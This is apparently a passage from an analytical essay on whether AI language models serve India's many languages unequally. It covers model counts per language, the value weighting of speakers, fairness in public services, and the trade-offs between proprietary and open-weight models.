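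The larger problem for India is that one label covers the whole country. Misra and colleagues class India as having a moderate amount of text in its main language, so a Santali speaker in Jharkhand counts the same as a Hindi speaker in Delhi. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) uses a similar country-level measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. That share could double in India without any new users who write in Odia. Microsoft estimates it from usage data for its own products, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population.

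The evidence for this premise is indirect. People who don't know English almost certainly lose out where models are weak, but there are no public figures on how many of India's AI users don't know English, or how many people without English stay away from AI because of this weakness.

### Premise 5: the loss is avoidable or unfair

The scarcity of text in Bodo or Santali might seem to be a loss that nobody could prevent. If so, it would be a misfortune, and calling it an injustice would need further argument.

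Past effort suggests otherwise. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Speaker numbers explained only about 30 percent of the variation in how many models a language had. A language with ten times as many speakers as another tended to have only about twice as many models.

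Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, has one. Several Saami languages of Finland also have far more models than their number of speakers would predict, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. If public support can do this for North Saami, a language can get models despite having few speakers and a lack of commercial interest.

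When the researchers ranked languages by number of models, the numbers fell fairly steadily down to Maithili, at rank 116, and much faster after it. Doubling the rank roughly halves the number of models before Maithili and cuts it to less than a third after it. Most languages ranked above Maithili are official languages of states or international bodies and have their own schools and publishers.

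Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not earn more citations, so academics had little career incentive to cover more languages.

Occhini and colleagues go further and conclude that inequality is widening exponentially. Their counts do show English gaining models faster than other languages, with up to 50,000 new ones a year. But a model on Hugging Face may be a minor variant of another, and the researchers acknowledge that extra English models add little and that their counts do not measure quality. The number of English models can rise quickly even as the gap in how well models serve speakers of different languages shrinks, as it has for Hindi in the best general models. The widening gap in model counts is more worrying for languages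 that no model handles well.

Improving models in these languages costs money that could help people in other ways. In NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's experiment, higher scores went with extra text in twelve relatively large languages. The same effort for Bodo would have to start by collecting or creating text, and would reach about 1.5 million people.

Whether this is worth doing depends on a value judgment that test scores cannot settle. The Blasi measure makes that judgment explicit through τ. If each speaker counts equally (τ = 1), the priorities are populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, even though technology already serves them fairly well. Intermediate values of τ favor languages that are both large and neglected, including Bengali and Urdu. Values near zero favor endangered languages with very few speakers.

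The argument is simpler for the public sector. When a government moves health advice or benefit applications to a chatbot, citizens who speak a poorly supported language lose something the state owes all citizens equally. That is unfair whether or not a company could profit from supporting Santali. The claim of unfairness is weaker for a commercial chatbot that people are free to ignore.

### Dependence on proprietary models

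Some critics see a further inequality in India's reliance on models that foreign companies own. This differs from the other claims because dependence alone creates inequality between countries and companies, not between languages. An English-speaking lawyer in Mumbai depends on OpenAI or Google as much as a Tamil-speaking farmer does.

Ownership of a model can become a language problem when the owner decides which languages deserve attention. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* argues that laboratories in San Francisco use mainly English data to shape how chatbots respond, and that countries adopting AI may lack the means to evaluate it themselves. If a company neglects Bodo in a closed model, Bodo speakers can only ask for improvements. With an open-weight model, a university in Assam could train it further on more Bodo text, or replace a tokenizer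 that breaks every word into fragments.

Open weights also make it easier to test models. Except for GPT-5, Bhat and colleagues chose open models for Samiksha so that their questions would not leak to developers. They also used open models as judges because running more than a million evaluations on their own machines was cheaper and gave them more control. The open models performed well, and human raters gave the two first places to Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B.

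However, these winners are not evidence for national models, because Qwen comes from China's Alibaba and Gemma from Google. Four of the human raters' top five models were Qwen models, so at most one was Indian. Bhat and colleagues excluded Param-1, from India's BharatGen project, from the human ratings because of inconsistencies in its Hindi. Param-1 has only 2.9 billion parameters, so these inconsistencies are more likely due to its size than its origin, but national projects with limited funds find it hard to match the size of larger models.

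An Indian developer may also serve Indian languages unequally. Sarvam-M's inherited tokenizer handles Odia far worse than Hindi, although the company's later tokenizer is much better. A publicly funded Indian developer that concentrated on Hindi could leave Santali speakers no better off than a foreign developer would, and the money spent on it would not be available for collecting Santali text.

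Independence is also hard to achieve. Google Cloud provides the computing credits for Indic LLM-Arena, the platform meant to give India its own way of judging models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud & IIT Madras Launch Indic Arena*. The same announcement offered Indian organisations more local hardware for running Google's Gemini models, to meet requirements to keep data in India. That would address one worry about dependence, where the data is kept, but deepen reliance on Google's chips and models.

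The practical case for proprietary models is that refusing them could hurt the people whom independence is supposed to help. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro follow instructions in Indian languages much more reliably than Gemma 3 27B. A health service that chose a weaker model for the sake of independence would serve its patients less well.

Raters in Samiksha often preferred the open models, which complicates this argument but doesn't overturn it, because the raters could not check the medical facts. The case for public investment is strongest for resources that any developer can use, such as text in the smaller languages and tests that native speakers have checked. These would help Bodo and Santali speakers whether the best model came from India, China or the United States.
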